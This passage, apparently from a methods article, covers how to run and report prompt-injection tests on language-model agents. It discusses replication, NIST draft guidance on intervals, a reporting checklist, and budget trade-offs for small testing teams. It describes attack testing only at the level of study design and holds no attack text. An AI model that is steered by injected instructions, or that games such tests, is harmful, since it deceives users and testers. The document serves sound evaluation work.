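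Independent replications of prompt-injection results are hard to find. The closest example among the eight cases is the British implementation of AgentDojo. Its rate for GPT-4o was lower, but it used different code and probably different tasks, so the difference doesn't show that the original was wrong.

Government bodies could do more of this work, especially where the attacks are private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that began in July 2026 and tests models on data their developers have not seen. The programme starts with models that process images as well as text. CAISI (renamed CAISSI by October) also works with private testers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers the first result of one such partnership, a benchmark for risks in chemistry. Either arrangement would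 suit a private injection test, since the outside body could hold the kit and run it on each new model.

### What a report should contain

Official guidance already covers part of what a comparison should report. In January 2026 NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and advises testers not to generalise beyond what a benchmark was meant to measure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft also suggests reporting results for individual items and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The draft is mainly about capabilities, but according to the draft, many of the practices also apply to robustness.

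A second publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises it, two models can differ clearly on a benchmark but not on similar questions in general, because the interval for the general result must also account for the choice of questions. Most readers of an injection test want the general result.

NIST also recommends a generalised linear mixed model, which jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. In its tests on 22 language models, this often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods. It requires more assumptions but offers ways to check some of them. A tester with hundreds of varied scenarios and several models might find it worthwhile.

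A report on an injection test should contain at least the following:

- the definition of success, whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios, and the attempt budget
- who attacked, what they knew, how long they worked, and which model they developed the attacks against
- the number of scenarios, attacker goals and user tasks, how the tester chose them, and the version of the test kit
- the exact model, which Evertz and colleagues would identify by endpoint version, commit ID (the label of one revision of a downloaded model) or access date, with the quantization level for an open model
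- the provider, standing instructions, tools, temperature, reasoning setting and safeguards
- the dates of the first and last attempts on each model
- the judge's version and settings, with its error rates on each model and the number of labelled replies behind them
- successes and attempts for each scenario and model, with any runs the tester excluded and the reason
- the interval, its confidence level, the method and the grouping, plus the number of comparisons made and which ones the tester had planned
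- what outsiders can obtain, who else has rerun any of it, and who paid

This fits on about a page, apart from the results for each scenario, which can go in a separate file.

### What a small team can leave out

Most of the procedure takes little time or money. A tester can write down the estimand, save the model version, alternate the two models and keep a count for each scenario without making any extra queries. A dated file is enough for advance registration. These steps are worth keeping on any budget because the tester can't add them later. A better interval can wait, since anyone with the counts can calculate it.

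The main expenses are queries, labelling and the development of attacks. The International Network's guidance treats it as an open question whether versions of a test that use less computation count as good practice, so a small team has to make its own choices and explain them.

With 200 runs per model, the team should usually try 200 scenarios once each rather than 40 scenarios five times each. In Anthropic's browser test, the outcomes of attempts at the same scenario had a correlation of at least 0.35. With a correlation of 0.35, five attempts at each of 40 scenarios give about as much information as 83 independent trials. Wu and Lim found nine successes in their first experiment, with one call per case, and the same number in their later five-call check.

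Researchers at Princeton University argue for the opposite priority. They ran each task five times in their study of 14 models, and want NIST to make repetition a basic requirement instead of a matter of cost. They point out that a model that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably. This is a good reason for some repetition, but not for running everything five times. A team could run every scenario once and repeat a random 20 four more times, which adds 80 runs per model. The exception is a test that measures success within several tries, because repeated attempts are part of the measurement.

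Labelling replies by hand is worth keeping when a model is the judge. At a minute each, 100 replies take less than two hours per model. If a program checks the agent's actions, the team can instead read every apparent success and a few dozen apparent failures. The team can skip a mixed model and automatic clustering, because grouping attacks by known idea is simpler and usually good enough. It can also skip adaptive attacks if it limits its claim to the static attack set. An outside rerun of the whole test would be useful but isn't necessary. A colleague from another team can rescore the logs in an afternoon instead.

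The number of independent scenarios is the hardest thing to reduce. In the example with models A and B, the two models had different outcomes in 12% of the scenarios. At that rate, 40 scenarios would include about five with different outcomes, and even if the same model did worse in all five, the exact p-value would be 0.06. A team limited to 40 scenarios can still publish the attacks that worked and the count for each scenario, but it should not say which model is safer unless the gap is much larger than in this example.
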